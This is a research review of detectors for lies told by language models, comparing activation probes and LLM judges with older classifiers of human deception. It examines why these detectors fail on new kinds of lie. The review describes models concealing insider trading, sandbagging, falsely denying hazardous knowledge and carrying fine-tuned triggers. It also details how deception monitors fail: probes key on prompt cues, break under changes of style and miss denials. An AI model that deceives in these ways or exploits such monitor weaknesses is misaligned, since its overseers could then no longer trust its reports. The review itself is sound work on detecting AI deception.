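The classifier scored 33 percent on Bluff, the radio game with true and invented stories. It caught 13 percent of the lies, although Papantoniou and colleagues write that it identified only the truthful texts. Half of the stories it labelled as lies were true. That works out at about 46 stories labelled as lies, 23 of them wrongly, and leaves 66 true stories and 23 lies labelled correctly. The total of 89 happens to equal the score from labelling every story truthful, since 89 of the 267 stories are true.

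The classifier was slightly worse than that guess at telling the stories apart, because it labeled about 26 percent of the true stories as lies but only 13 percent of the invented ones. Some cues apparently misled the classifier. Papantoniou and colleagues identify text length as a likely cause, since lies are longer than truths in Bluff but shorter in the four training datasets.

They also describe a similar test by Hernández-Castañeda and colleagues (2017) on book reviews, hotel reviews and opinions on three topics. Accuracy averaged 86 percent when the classifier was trained and tested on the same dataset, and ranged from 52 to 64 percent when it was trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth.

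### One model for all deception datasets

Loconte and colleagues propose combining deception datasets from many languages and settings and fine-tuning a language model on all of them. They hope this "foundation model of deception" would learn cues that hold across languages, topics and forms of deception, and that researchers could use it as a shared starting point for further fine-tuning.

Classifiers trained on four datasets failed to transfer, but training on dozens might still reveal a common pattern. The meta-analysis alone covers 97 datasets, though many are similar, since 82 percent of the reports used English data and 64 percent studied fabrication rather than subtler forms such as omissions. A large model could also learn a separate rule for each dataset and do well on held-out texts from all of them without finding a common pattern.

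To show that a model had learned general cues, researchers would have to test it on a whole type of lie left out of training, not just on one set of hotel reviews after training on ten others. The truths and lies in the test should come from the same people, writing for the same purpose, so that recognising the source doesn't help. With no labelled examples from the target, the model should beat both the best constant guess and the best model trained on a single dataset. About 1,100 test texts would give a margin of error of three percentage points for an accuracy near 50 percent. The result would be more convincing if it held for several types of lie and accuracy rose as the training data covered more types.

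Researchers could test whether training on lies gives a model a better starting point for a new domain. They would fine-tune a model already trained to detect lies and an ordinary language model on the same 100 labelled texts from that domain, then repeat this with 300 and 1,000. If the lie-trained model did better with few examples, using it would reduce labelling costs even if it had learned no general cue to lying. Researchers would still have to label the first 100 texts.

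## Do detectors of AI deception fail in the same way?

The best-studied detectors of lies told by AI systems have much the same problem as classifiers of human lies. They separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly on the kind of lie in their training data, but on some other kinds they do no better than guessing, or worse. The causes may differ in part, because most of these detectors don't use the text.

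In this research, a language model lies if it asserts something it believes to be false. Researchers take its beliefs to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie.

### Reading the text or the activations

A text-based detector uses only what the model wrote. It can be a classifier, like the ones for hotel reviews, trained on labelled outputs, or another language model that researchers prompt to act as a judge.

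A probe is a small classifier that gets the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes a text. Llama 3.3 70B, a free model from Meta used in several of these experiments, has 8,192 of them for each piece of a word at each layer. Most probes are logistic regressions with activations in place of word counts:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, usually averaged over the answer, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. To get w·h, multiply each activation by its weight and add the results. An even simpler probe uses a w computed without fitting, as the average activations for lies minus the average for honest answers.

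Researchers usually get their training examples by instructing a model to lie about simple facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers feed the model a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They ignore the last five word pieces so that the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true.

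The honest and deceptive examples use the same words, which removes the differences in wording that helped classifiers on the hotel reviews. But their instructions still differ, and the model never has to deceive anyone.

### Seven kinds of lie

In 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench to test detectors on more varied lies. It has 72,863 lies and honest answers, written by four open-weight models, as Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies*. The seven datasets differ in why the model lies and in whether the lie is about the world or about the model itself:

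- Instructed deception: the model states falsehoods about the world because its instructions encourage it to.
- Convincing game: the model has to convince the user of something untrue, for example that it is human.
- Insider trading: the model conceals that it traded on inside information.
- Harm-pressure choice: in a harmful context, such as a request for help with a bioweapon, the model picks a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly.
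- Harm-pressure knowledge report: the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does.
- Gender secret: a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender and denies knowing it.
- Soft trigger: a fine-tuned model gives false answers when a trigger appears.

Kretschmar and colleagues tested three probes and a language model acting as a judge. They trained the first probe, the Mean Probe, on instruction pairs. For the second probe, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in "No" as the model's answer, and used the activations at that word. They trained the third probe on the benchmark itself to estimate the best achievable result.

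The judge did best overall but couldn't detect the lies in the knowledge report, because whether "I don't know" is a lie depends on what the model knows. Only the probe trained on the benchmark detected them. Probes trained on instruction pairs had balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets at the benchmark's cut-off, which flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests.

The table shows AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the Mean Probe, which uses layer 20, and for a probe Al Zami and colleagues trained the same way at layer 40.

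| Lie type | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gender secret | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.12 | 0.94 |

At layer 20, the probe did well on the three datasets where the prompt encourages lying and failed on the other three, as one would expect if it detected encouragement to lie. But at layer 40, the result fell below chance on insider trading and rose to 0.94 on the knowledge report, so results from a single layer are misleading about what transfers.

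Despite its score of 0.94, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies in the knowledge report at the benchmark's cut-off. It ranked most lies above most honest answers, but every lie fell below the cut-off.

The wording of the answers may also explain the Mean Probe's AUC of 0.12, with lying playing little part. In Llama's knowledge report, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial has an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that scored every denial below every other answer would have an AUC of 0.084, close to the Mean Probe's 0.12.

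### From one kind of lie to another

The below-chance result also appears with another model and different training data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on the usual kind of training data plus 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four of the benchmark's datasets, all left out of training. The last column shows results for a probe trained on half of each test dataset and tested on the other half, using activations at the follow-up question.

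| Lie type | Logistic probe, early layer | Logistic probe, later layer | Trained on the same dataset, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

So the lies were detectable, but not by probes trained on other data. More flexible probes didn't help. Five ways of fitting a probe gave AUCs between 0.41 and 0.48, averaged over the datasets and layers. Training on a mix of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best choice for any of the four datasets.

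Moustafa and colleagues conclude that a model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. But the wording of the denials could again explain the result. On another model, Gemma 2 27B, the same kind of probe had an AUC of 0.35 on the knowledge report, so at least the strength of the reversal varies between models.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on three datasets of 2,000 examples each and tested every combination of training and test dataset, much as Panda and Levitan had done for human lies. The first dataset has true and deliberately false answers to factual questions. The second has role-play that requires a character to deceive. The third comes from MASK, a benchmark of statements that contradict what the model believes. The table gives AUCs for the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of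 Google's Gemma 3.

| Trained on | Facts | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.000 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Across the study's four model sizes, the average AUC was 0.997 on the training dataset and 0.52 on the others. An AUC of 0.147 means the probe ranked an honest answer above a lie about 85 percent of the time.

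(Kumar's study contradicts itself on the size of the loss. A follow-up analysis gives averages of 0.71 and 0.60 for the two largest models on what it describes as the same transfers, while the full table of results gives 0.58 and 0.42. Both sets of figures are far below 0.99.)

Probes transfer much better between similar kinds of truth and falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues made datasets of five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but their AUC was only about 0.55 on two further datasets.

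One of those two contains what the researchers call sycophantic lies. They asked the model science questions, then repeated them with a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise and proposed an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled its reply a lie. But the model may have changed its mind because it trusted, say, someone with a doctorate in mathematics, so some of these replies may be sincere.

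In the other dataset, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest. The user expects false statements, so true ones count as lies. That isn't deception in the ordinary sense. A probe for false statements is expected to fail here, so its failure is little evidence of whether deception detectors transfer.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a general direction for truth, which training on one dataset fails to find. The joint test has the same weakness as the mixed test of FLAN-T5 on opinions, memories and plans, since the probe had already seen examples from every dataset. Even a linear probe can combine several rules. If one direction varies only among factual statements and another only among sycophantic answers, their sum can separate truth from deception in both.

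They also found that transfer from probe A to probe B's dataset is almost perfectly predictable (R² = 0.98) from

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A) × (w_B·Σw_B))

where w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B separates the lies there almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate with B's will separate them too, so the high R² is unsurprising. Computing the similarity also requires probe B, which requires labelled examples from the target.

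### A different probe for each lie

A set of specialised probes might cover every kind of lie even if no single probe does. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for Gemma 2 9B with many instruction pairs and tested them on ten datasets, including MASK, parts of Liars' Bench and data on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on ability tests). Some pairs only reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, while others each targeted one of sixteen kinds of deception, such as white lies, bluffing or concealment.

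In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in AUC, while the set of facts in the training data accounted for 2.5 percent and the layer for 2.7 percent.

| Probe | Average AUC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single general-purpose probe | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

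The standard probe's AUC ranged from 0.984 on the convincing game to 0.374 on one of the MASK datasets. On sandbagging it was 0.518, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported AUCs above 0.96 with a similar probe on other data.

The 0.797 is too optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after testing all of them on it. One dataset has just 27 lies and 27 honest answers. If sixteen independent probes guessed on it, the best would have an AUC of about 0.64 on average. (The real probes' scores are correlated, so the inflation is smaller.)

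Two further tests suggest that matching the probe to the lie helps somewhat. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. On artificial datasets that each contained one kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the top three probes in only 8. To choose a matching probe, someone monitoring a model also has to know in advance which kind of lie to expect.

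Even the best specialised probes scored well below probes trained on the test datasets themselves, which had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

### Detecting the instruction to lie

A probe trained on instruction pairs can succeed in training by recognising the instruction. Kumar tested for this by exploiting the fact that models often disobeyed. In 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples in the factual dataset, the model may have given the correct answer despite instructions to lie. The probes did equally well whether or not the model had actually lied, with AUCs of 0.998 to 1.000 in both groups. (The two groups add up to all 400 test examples, though only 200 should be deceptive, so it's unclear how Kumar divided them.)

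Kumar thinks this result suggests that the probes recognise a deceptive prompt. Natarajan and colleagues think their own probes detect the intent to deceive. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the intent always comes from an instruction, but they predict different results for a model that lies without being told to.

Natarajan and colleagues gave a model the role of a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully. The standard probe still flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions to state the opposite of the facts did not.

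Probes can also fail when a model's style changes. Kumar told the models to answer like a pirate, in slang, sarcastically or in one of five other styles, and tested the probe trained on factual questions. The average AUC was 0.76 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.49 for the one with 27 billion. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the larger model's probe averaged 0.98 on the other four.

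Kumar attributes the collapse entirely to narrow training data, but the second experiment also used a different layer. At that layer, the probe trained without extra styles already had an average AUC of 0.92 on the same four styles, so the added styles account for about 0.06 of the improvement. They also don't change the kind of lie, so the result doesn't show that adding styles would help a probe detect a new kind.

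### Near-perfect transfer across languages and models

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), where a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUC of 1.0 on lies about science and history. A probe trained on English lies also had an AUC of 1.0 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

Nyoma even transferred probes between models with different internal structures. Activations from two models aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one of three small models had an average AUC of 0.93 on the other two. The average was 0.82 when both the model and the way of getting it to lie differed from those used in training.

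*Rift* also proposes a detector that needs no labelled lies. It arranges a model's activations for a text in a matrix and measures how complex the matrix is:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix varies along each of its main directions, so the residual rank is higher when the activations are harder to summarise in eight directions. In every pair of a lie and an honest answer to the same question, the lie had the higher residual rank. This held for all three models tested without fine-tuning (18, 40 and 34 pairs) and for two GPT-2 models that Nyoma had fine-tuned to give wrong answers after a trigger. But picking the lie out of a pair is easier than judging a single answer, because one of the two is certain to be a lie.

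The lies varied much less than the list of topics, languages and models suggests, because nearly all were false answers to simple factual questions. The tests across topics used only 12 facts per topic and drew every lie from the same role-play prompt, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise that prompt. In a second format, a bluffing game, the model chose its own false answers but was still prompted to make someone believe something untrue.

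Nyoma also controlled for length by adding filler to the honest prompts until they were as long as the deceptive ones. The language results and the transfer between two of the models held up. For the third model, Phi-3, one AUC dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, and the cause is unresolved. The filler matches the prompts' length but doesn't give the honest ones an instruction comparable to the instruction to lie.

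These findings fit those of Ying and colleagues, whose probes also transferred well among simple true and false statements. They don't conflict with the failures on Liars' Bench, because Nyoma tested the probes only on instructed lies about simple facts and didn't test the probes or residual rank on false denials of knowledge. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. An independent test of residual rank on false denials of knowledge would show whether it detects more than wrong answers to factual questions.

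### Roles and knowledge

Al Zami and colleagues tried to find directions that don't depend on any one dataset of lies. They had models answer the same questions while playing deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones to get a persona direction.

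On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one dataset had an average AUC of 0.73 on the others, compared with 0.92 for the persona direction. The persona direction also did better than these probes by 0.09 on Mistral and 0.18 on Gemma, but worse by 0.11 on Qwen. Getting Qwen to stay in character more often didn't solve the problem.

The researchers compared their method with directions from randomly chosen characters, a stricter control than most probe studies use. The persona direction had higher average transfer than the random directions, but the improvement from adding ten new characters to an earlier set was within the range that random additions produced.

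They also controlled for wording by comparing identical replies. In the knowledge report, Llama wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." as a lie 78 times and as an honest answer 112 times. On these replies, the persona direction had an AUC of 0.72, while random directions reached up to 0.73. Its success on the full dataset therefore came mainly from recognising denials.

Al Zami and colleagues built a second direction to detect whether the model could answer a question. They used 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first. On the identical denials, this knowledge direction had an AUC of 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral, above the range of random directions. Its AUC was barely above that range on Qwen and within it on Gemma, for which there were only 34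 lies.

This is the best evidence among these studies that activations can contain information about a lie that the reply's wording does not. It isn't conclusive, because the lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, and an ordinary probe did about as well on Llama. In an outside competition, a detector that added the two directions would have ranked 16th of 30 on the eight datasets the researchers could test, while the ordinary instruction-pair probe would have ranked fifth. When the cut-off was set to flag 1 percent of honest answers, none of the six detectors tested this way caught half of the lies on any model.

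### Judges and word counts on AI lies

Text-based detectors are the closest parallel to classifiers of human lies, but researchers have tested them less on new datasets. Kumar trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF-weighted words from the models' answers to factual questions. Even on the dataset it was trained on, its AUC was only about 0.48 to 0.56, while the probes scored almost 1. The text classifier did little better than chance because a false answer to one question uses the same sort of words as a true answer to another. Its results therefore can't show whether text-based detectors lose accuracy on a new dataset.

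*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with judges on arguments that models wrote for right and wrong answers to exam-style questions. Probes were near chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models with 7 billion or more, and over 90 percent on those trained to reason. As a judge, GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

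The difference between the judges probably comes more from factual accuracy than from skill at spotting deception. Every deceptive argument in this dataset is for a wrong answer, so a judge that can produce the right answer can detect the lie by checking the facts. Fact-checking wouldn't work on the human arguments in DeFaBel, where people defended true claims they didn't believe, and larger models hardly did better than smaller ones there. Boxo and colleagues used a single dataset, so their comparison doesn't show whether judges or probes transfer better.

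Judges may have an advantage when they can read more than the answer. Al Zami and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues of models fine-tuned to lie. The researchers first verified that the models still held the beliefs they denied. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models, but a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well. The winner of one track of the competition used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

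### Which parallels hold

Probes offer the clearest parallel to trained classifiers of human lies, because both can be almost perfect on their training dataset and useless on another. How much performance they lose on average depends on which datasets researchers choose. Kumar's probes averaged near chance on unfamiliar datasets, as did Panda and Levitan's classifiers. The single-dataset probes that Al Zami and colleagues trained for Llama had an average AUC of 0.73, which corresponds to about 67 percent accuracy if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Both kinds of detector also transfer easily between some datasets, such as hotel and restaurant reviews for the classifiers, and definitions and empirical facts for the probes.

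Some of the confounds are also similar. A classifier can detect that text was written for a crowdsourcing site, and a probe can detect an instruction to lie, instead of the lie itself. The evidence of confounding is stronger for probes in one respect, because Kumar showed that they did equally well when the model had disobeyed the instruction.

Training on several datasets may help probes more than it has helped text classifiers. Al Zami and colleagues held out each of six datasets in turn, training a probe on the other five and testing it on the one held out. The average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for training on a single dataset. When Papantoniou and colleagues did the same with human texts, their classifiers did not clearly beat giving every text the same label. But most of the six AI datasets include prompts that encourage or instruct the model to lie, so a probe could do well on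 the held-out dataset by recognising such prompts. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) addresses this problem with probes trained on instructed lies and tested on spontaneous ones, and vice versa.

It is unclear whether text classifiers trained on one kind of AI lie fail on another, because Kumar's word-based classifier failed even on its own dataset and the judges in these studies weren't trained on labelled lies. The judges share one limit with readers of human text, because a sincere "I don't know" and a false one can be the same sentence. Researchers can look for the difference in a model's activations, which they can't do for the author of a hotel review.

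## How should a classifier for deceptive AI outputs be trained and tested?

Researchers should test a detector of AI lies on a kind of lie missing from its training data, using lies and honest replies that the model wrote under the same prompt. Few published tests meet both conditions. Every test also depends on its labels, and researchers disagree about whether many of the false statements in current datasets are lies.

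### When a false answer counts as a lie

A model that gives a false answer may be mistaken rather than lying. To rule this out, researchers ask it the same question without any pressure to lie and compare the answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how Liars' Bench does this. A statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" entered the instructed-deception dataset only if the model had judged it correctly under at least four neutral prompts. When the model is told to deceive, a wrong answer counts as a lie and a correct answer counts as honest.

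The other datasets rely on similar comparisons, which require stable neutral answers. Mistral and Qwen didn't describe themselves consistently, so the convincing game has no data for either.

These labels are better than most labels on human lies, because a hotel reviewer can't give five independent answers to the same question. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such labels don't establish strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. They have three objections.

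The false answer may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any idea of what they think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. One way to test this is to change what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play, and keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, is probably acting from habit.

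The model may also be playing a part, like an actor whose false lines on stage deceive nobody. One MASK prompt casts it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a novel-style scene that described the agent's "posture ramrod straight". When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, its answer was very often an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer.

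Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing, although the same request almost always ended its role-play on MASK prompts. The effect didn't last when the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen". So when Gemini says it is Qwen, it may be sincere, even though it gives a different answer to a neutral prompt.

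The objections apply to some datasets more than others. A model told to give the wrong answer about Bishkek probably hasn't changed its belief about Kyrgyzstan, because it was told that the answer is wrong. The third objection is therefore fairly weak for instructed lies, but the second applies to them, since the model may only be following instructions. The third applies more to the convincing game, because that game concerns what the model says about itself.

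To detect lies, researchers don't have to prove a strategic motive, but they still have to know what the model believes. Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this problem. One is to label a reply deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Those labels are clear, but every lie without such a statement gets labeled "honest", and the detector may only learn to spot talk about deceiving. Another is to study agents, because their actions can contradict their words, but these contradictions often have several innocent explanations.

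Their most original proposal needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, and one gets the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector works. It might still have learned to recognise a player's role instead of lies, as can happen in Mafia, so they also suggest testing it on related games.

### One prompt for truths, another for lies

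A system prompt is the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In the instructed-deception dataset, one system prompt instructs the model to answer truthfully and another instructs it to deceive by giving the wrong answer. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked about Bishkek with the truthful prompt, it confirmed that Bishkek is a city and added that it is the capital of Kyrgyzstan. With the deceptive prompt, it replied that Bishkek is "actually a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine".

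Suppose a researcher collects 100 replies under each prompt. All the replies under the honest prompt are true. Under the deceptive prompt, 70 are lies and 30 are correct because the model disobeyed. In this made-up example, the deceptive prompt also makes the model chattier, so 80 percent of the replies under it contain "actually", whether they are true or false. Only 10 percent of the replies under the honest prompt do. A classifier that flags every reply containing "actually" would get these results:

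| Comparison | Lies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and honest replies under different prompts | 80% | 10% | 85% |
| Lies and honest replies under the same deceptive prompt | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The classifier scores well in the first comparison only because it recognises the prompt's effect on style. The second comparison reveals this and needs no new data if the model sometimes disobeys. Kumar found that probes did equally well whether or not the model had obeyed, which also suggests that they detect the prompt's effect. Ranking the lies directly against true answers given despite an instruction to lie would be a sharper test. Kumar suggests that such probes could still flag a model that is working under deceptive instructions, even when its answer is correct.

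Matching the lengths of lies and honest replies is a weaker control. If lies run longer, a classifier can do well by counting words. Pairing replies of similar length prevents that, but the classifier can still rely on particular words, such as "actually".

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the wording of the same replies. If it does as well as a probe, the activations have added nothing. For instructed lies, Goyal and colleagues found that a classifier given only the text of the question and reply had an AUC of 0.80 on Mistral and 0.93 on Gemma, so much of the difference between these lies and truths is in the wording.

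However, a probe that outperforms a text-only classifier may still be detecting the deceptive prompt rather than deception in the reply. Kumar's probes, which far outperformed a text classifier, seem to have done this. Activations can carry traces of the system prompt that don't appear in the reply. Goyal and colleagues withheld the system prompt from their classifiers but included it when they reran the conversation through the model to compute the activations. Only the same-prompt comparison avoids this problem.

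### Training on instructed lies, testing on others

In a lie-detection study, Goyal and colleagues examined what an outside auditor needs to test an AI system. They varied access to the model, the number of labelled replies (100 to 3,000) and the size of the classifier. At the lowest level of access, the classifier got only the text. The next level added eight summary statistics of the probabilities the model gave to the words in its reply, and further levels added activations from up to six layers, starting near the output.

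They trained small neural networks on instructed lies by four models and tested them on three other lie types from Liars' Bench. The table shows AUCs after training on 3,000 replies. The first two rows are for the largest classifier, and the others are averages over five sizes. A dash means the benchmark has no such data for that model.

| Test data | Access | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
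| Instructed deception | Text | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Instructed deception | All levels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Convincing game | Text | 0.73 | – | – | 0.65 |
| Convincing game | All levels | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Text | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.53 | – |
| Harm-pressure choice | Text and word probabilities | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.76 | – |
| Harm-pressure choice | All levels | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
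| Knowledge report | Text | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.63 | – |
| Knowledge report | All levels | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| Knowledge report, denials only | All levels | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |

With full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on instructed lies to 0.67 on the new types. The text classifiers also lost accuracy, a drop that Kumar's experiment couldn't test for. The convincing game is the fairest test for text classifiers because its replies are full sentences. In the harm-pressure choice data, every reply is a single letter, so a text classifier has almost no text to classify, and its failure there is weak evidence about whether it transfers to new kinds of lies.

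The probe's AUC of 0.87 for Qwen on the knowledge report is weak evidence that the probe detects lies, because 540 of Qwen's 571 lies there are denials of knowledge, compared with 47 of its 2,000 honest replies. Flagging every denial would give an AUC of 0.96. When the test included only denials, the probe's AUC fell to 0.62, with a margin of error of about 0.08 because there are so few honest denials.

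More training data helped on instructed lies and slightly hurt on the other types. With full access, the average AUC on new lie types was 0.70 after training on 100 or 300 replies and 0.67 after 3,000. The effect varied a lot. Averaged over the levels with activations, going from 100 to 3,000 replies lowered the AUC by 0.16 for Mistral on harm-pressure choice but raised it by 0.07 for Gemma on the convincing game. Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra data makes the classifier fit one lie type more closely. The dataset also has fewer than 500 statements, so more and more of the extra replies were about statements already in the training set.

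Deeper access to the model also had mixed effects. On instructed lies, nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. On harm-pressure choice, Llama's and Mistral's lies were easier to detect from the text and word probabilities alone than when all the activations were added. Goyal and colleagues think the probabilities are less specific to one kind of lie than the activations are. Making the classifier 25 times larger raised the AUC on new lie types by only 0.03 on average.

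They also suspect that the classifiers partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. This fits the Llama results, where the loss was smallest on the convincing game, in which the system prompt can also include such an instruction.

Goyal and colleagues used only one source dataset, so we can't tell from their study whether training on harm-pressure lies would transfer better. Their results suggest that a researcher who already has a few hundred instructed lies should collect other kinds of lie instead of more instructed ones. They didn't test this, but Al Zami and colleagues found in their study of persona directions that probes trained on five datasets did better on a sixth than probes trained on one. The training set should also include honest replies written under deceptive prompts, so that the prompt alone doesn't predict the label.

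### Rules from the research on human lies

For twenty years, tests of human lie detection have produced results that looked better than they were. The rules below are inferences from those failures, though some researchers who study AI lies already follow several of them.

The test set should contain a type of lie that was absent from training. FLAN-T5 looked like a general lie detector only when its training data included examples of every type of lie in the test set. Randomly splitting all the available AI lies into training and test sets would produce similarly inflated results.

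Training and test data should also have separate topics and scenarios. A classifier trained on paid-for book reviews fell to chance on real ones once the topic no longer indicated the label. Goyal and colleagues put all replies about a statement on the same side of the split, which was necessary because each statement had 6 to 12 replies. The two harm-pressure datasets use the same set of questions about weapons and cyberattacks, so neither is an entirely new test for a classifier trained on the other.

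An average over several test datasets can hide the results that matter to a user. With human lies, the largest meta-analysis found a modest average loss, but Panda and Levitan's full table includes near-chance results. In the audit study, the average AUC was 0.67, but individual AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.87. Publishing the full table lets readers find the pair of datasets closest to their own use.

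Every score needs to be compared with the score from giving the same answer every time. Llama's harm-pressure choice data has 134 lies and 2,000 honest answers, so always answering "honest" is 94 percent accurate. AUC isn't inflated by this imbalance, but it doesn't show whether a simple rule, such as flagging every denial, would do as well as the classifier.

Researchers should also fix the cut-off before they look at the test labels, because a user will have no labels to adjust it with. They should choose the layer before the test too. Moustafa and colleagues kept their cut-off at a probability of 0.5. At the later of the two layers they tested, their logistic probe caught 99 percent of the lies in the convincing game, 76 percent in harm-pressure choice, 10 percent in gender secret and none in the knowledge report. The probe's AUC on harm-pressure choice was only 0.31, so it must also have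 flagged more than half of the honest answers there to catch that many lies. A report should therefore give both the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers flagged.

### How far the comparison with human lies holds

AI researchers have advantages over researchers who study human lies. They can produce thousands of labelled replies from one model, so the lies and the truths have the same "author", whereas different people wrote the true and fake hotel reviews. They can ask the model a question again with one word of the prompt changed, and the model won't remember the first attempt. They can also compare the activations behind two identical replies.

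In other respects, models are harder to study. Smith and colleagues argue that a model's beliefs depend much more on context than a person's or an animal's. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model also only produces text, so there is no separate action to compare with its words.

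The most serious doubt is whether instructed lies resemble lies that a model tells without being asked. Kumar treats this as an open question, as do Smith and colleagues. The comparison with paid-for reviews is an inference, but in both cases researchers requested the lies because real ones were hard to find and label, and the request itself may have left the traces that the classifier learned. Ease of collection also affects which lies get studied. Kumar planned a dataset of models deliberately failing ability tests, but dropped it because the models rarely complied.

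Researchers could test whether the lies a model tells on instruction resemble its spontaneous ones by training a classifier to tell the two apart, using lies by the same model on the same topics. Fornaciari and colleagues ran a similar test on book reviews, and their classifier succeeded. If a classifier also succeeded on the model's lies, the two kinds wouldn't be interchangeable, though a detector trained on one might still catch some of the other.

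Instructed lies are the right target for some purposes, such as an audit of whether a company has told its chatbot to mislead customers about a refund. But an auditor worried about a model that deceives its own developers needs evidence from unprompted lies, and Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers yet have enough examples of these that they can label with confidence.

The tests also need to be repeated for each new model, because Kumar's role-play probes transferred well to MASK lies on the smaller Gemma 3 models but failed on the larger ones.
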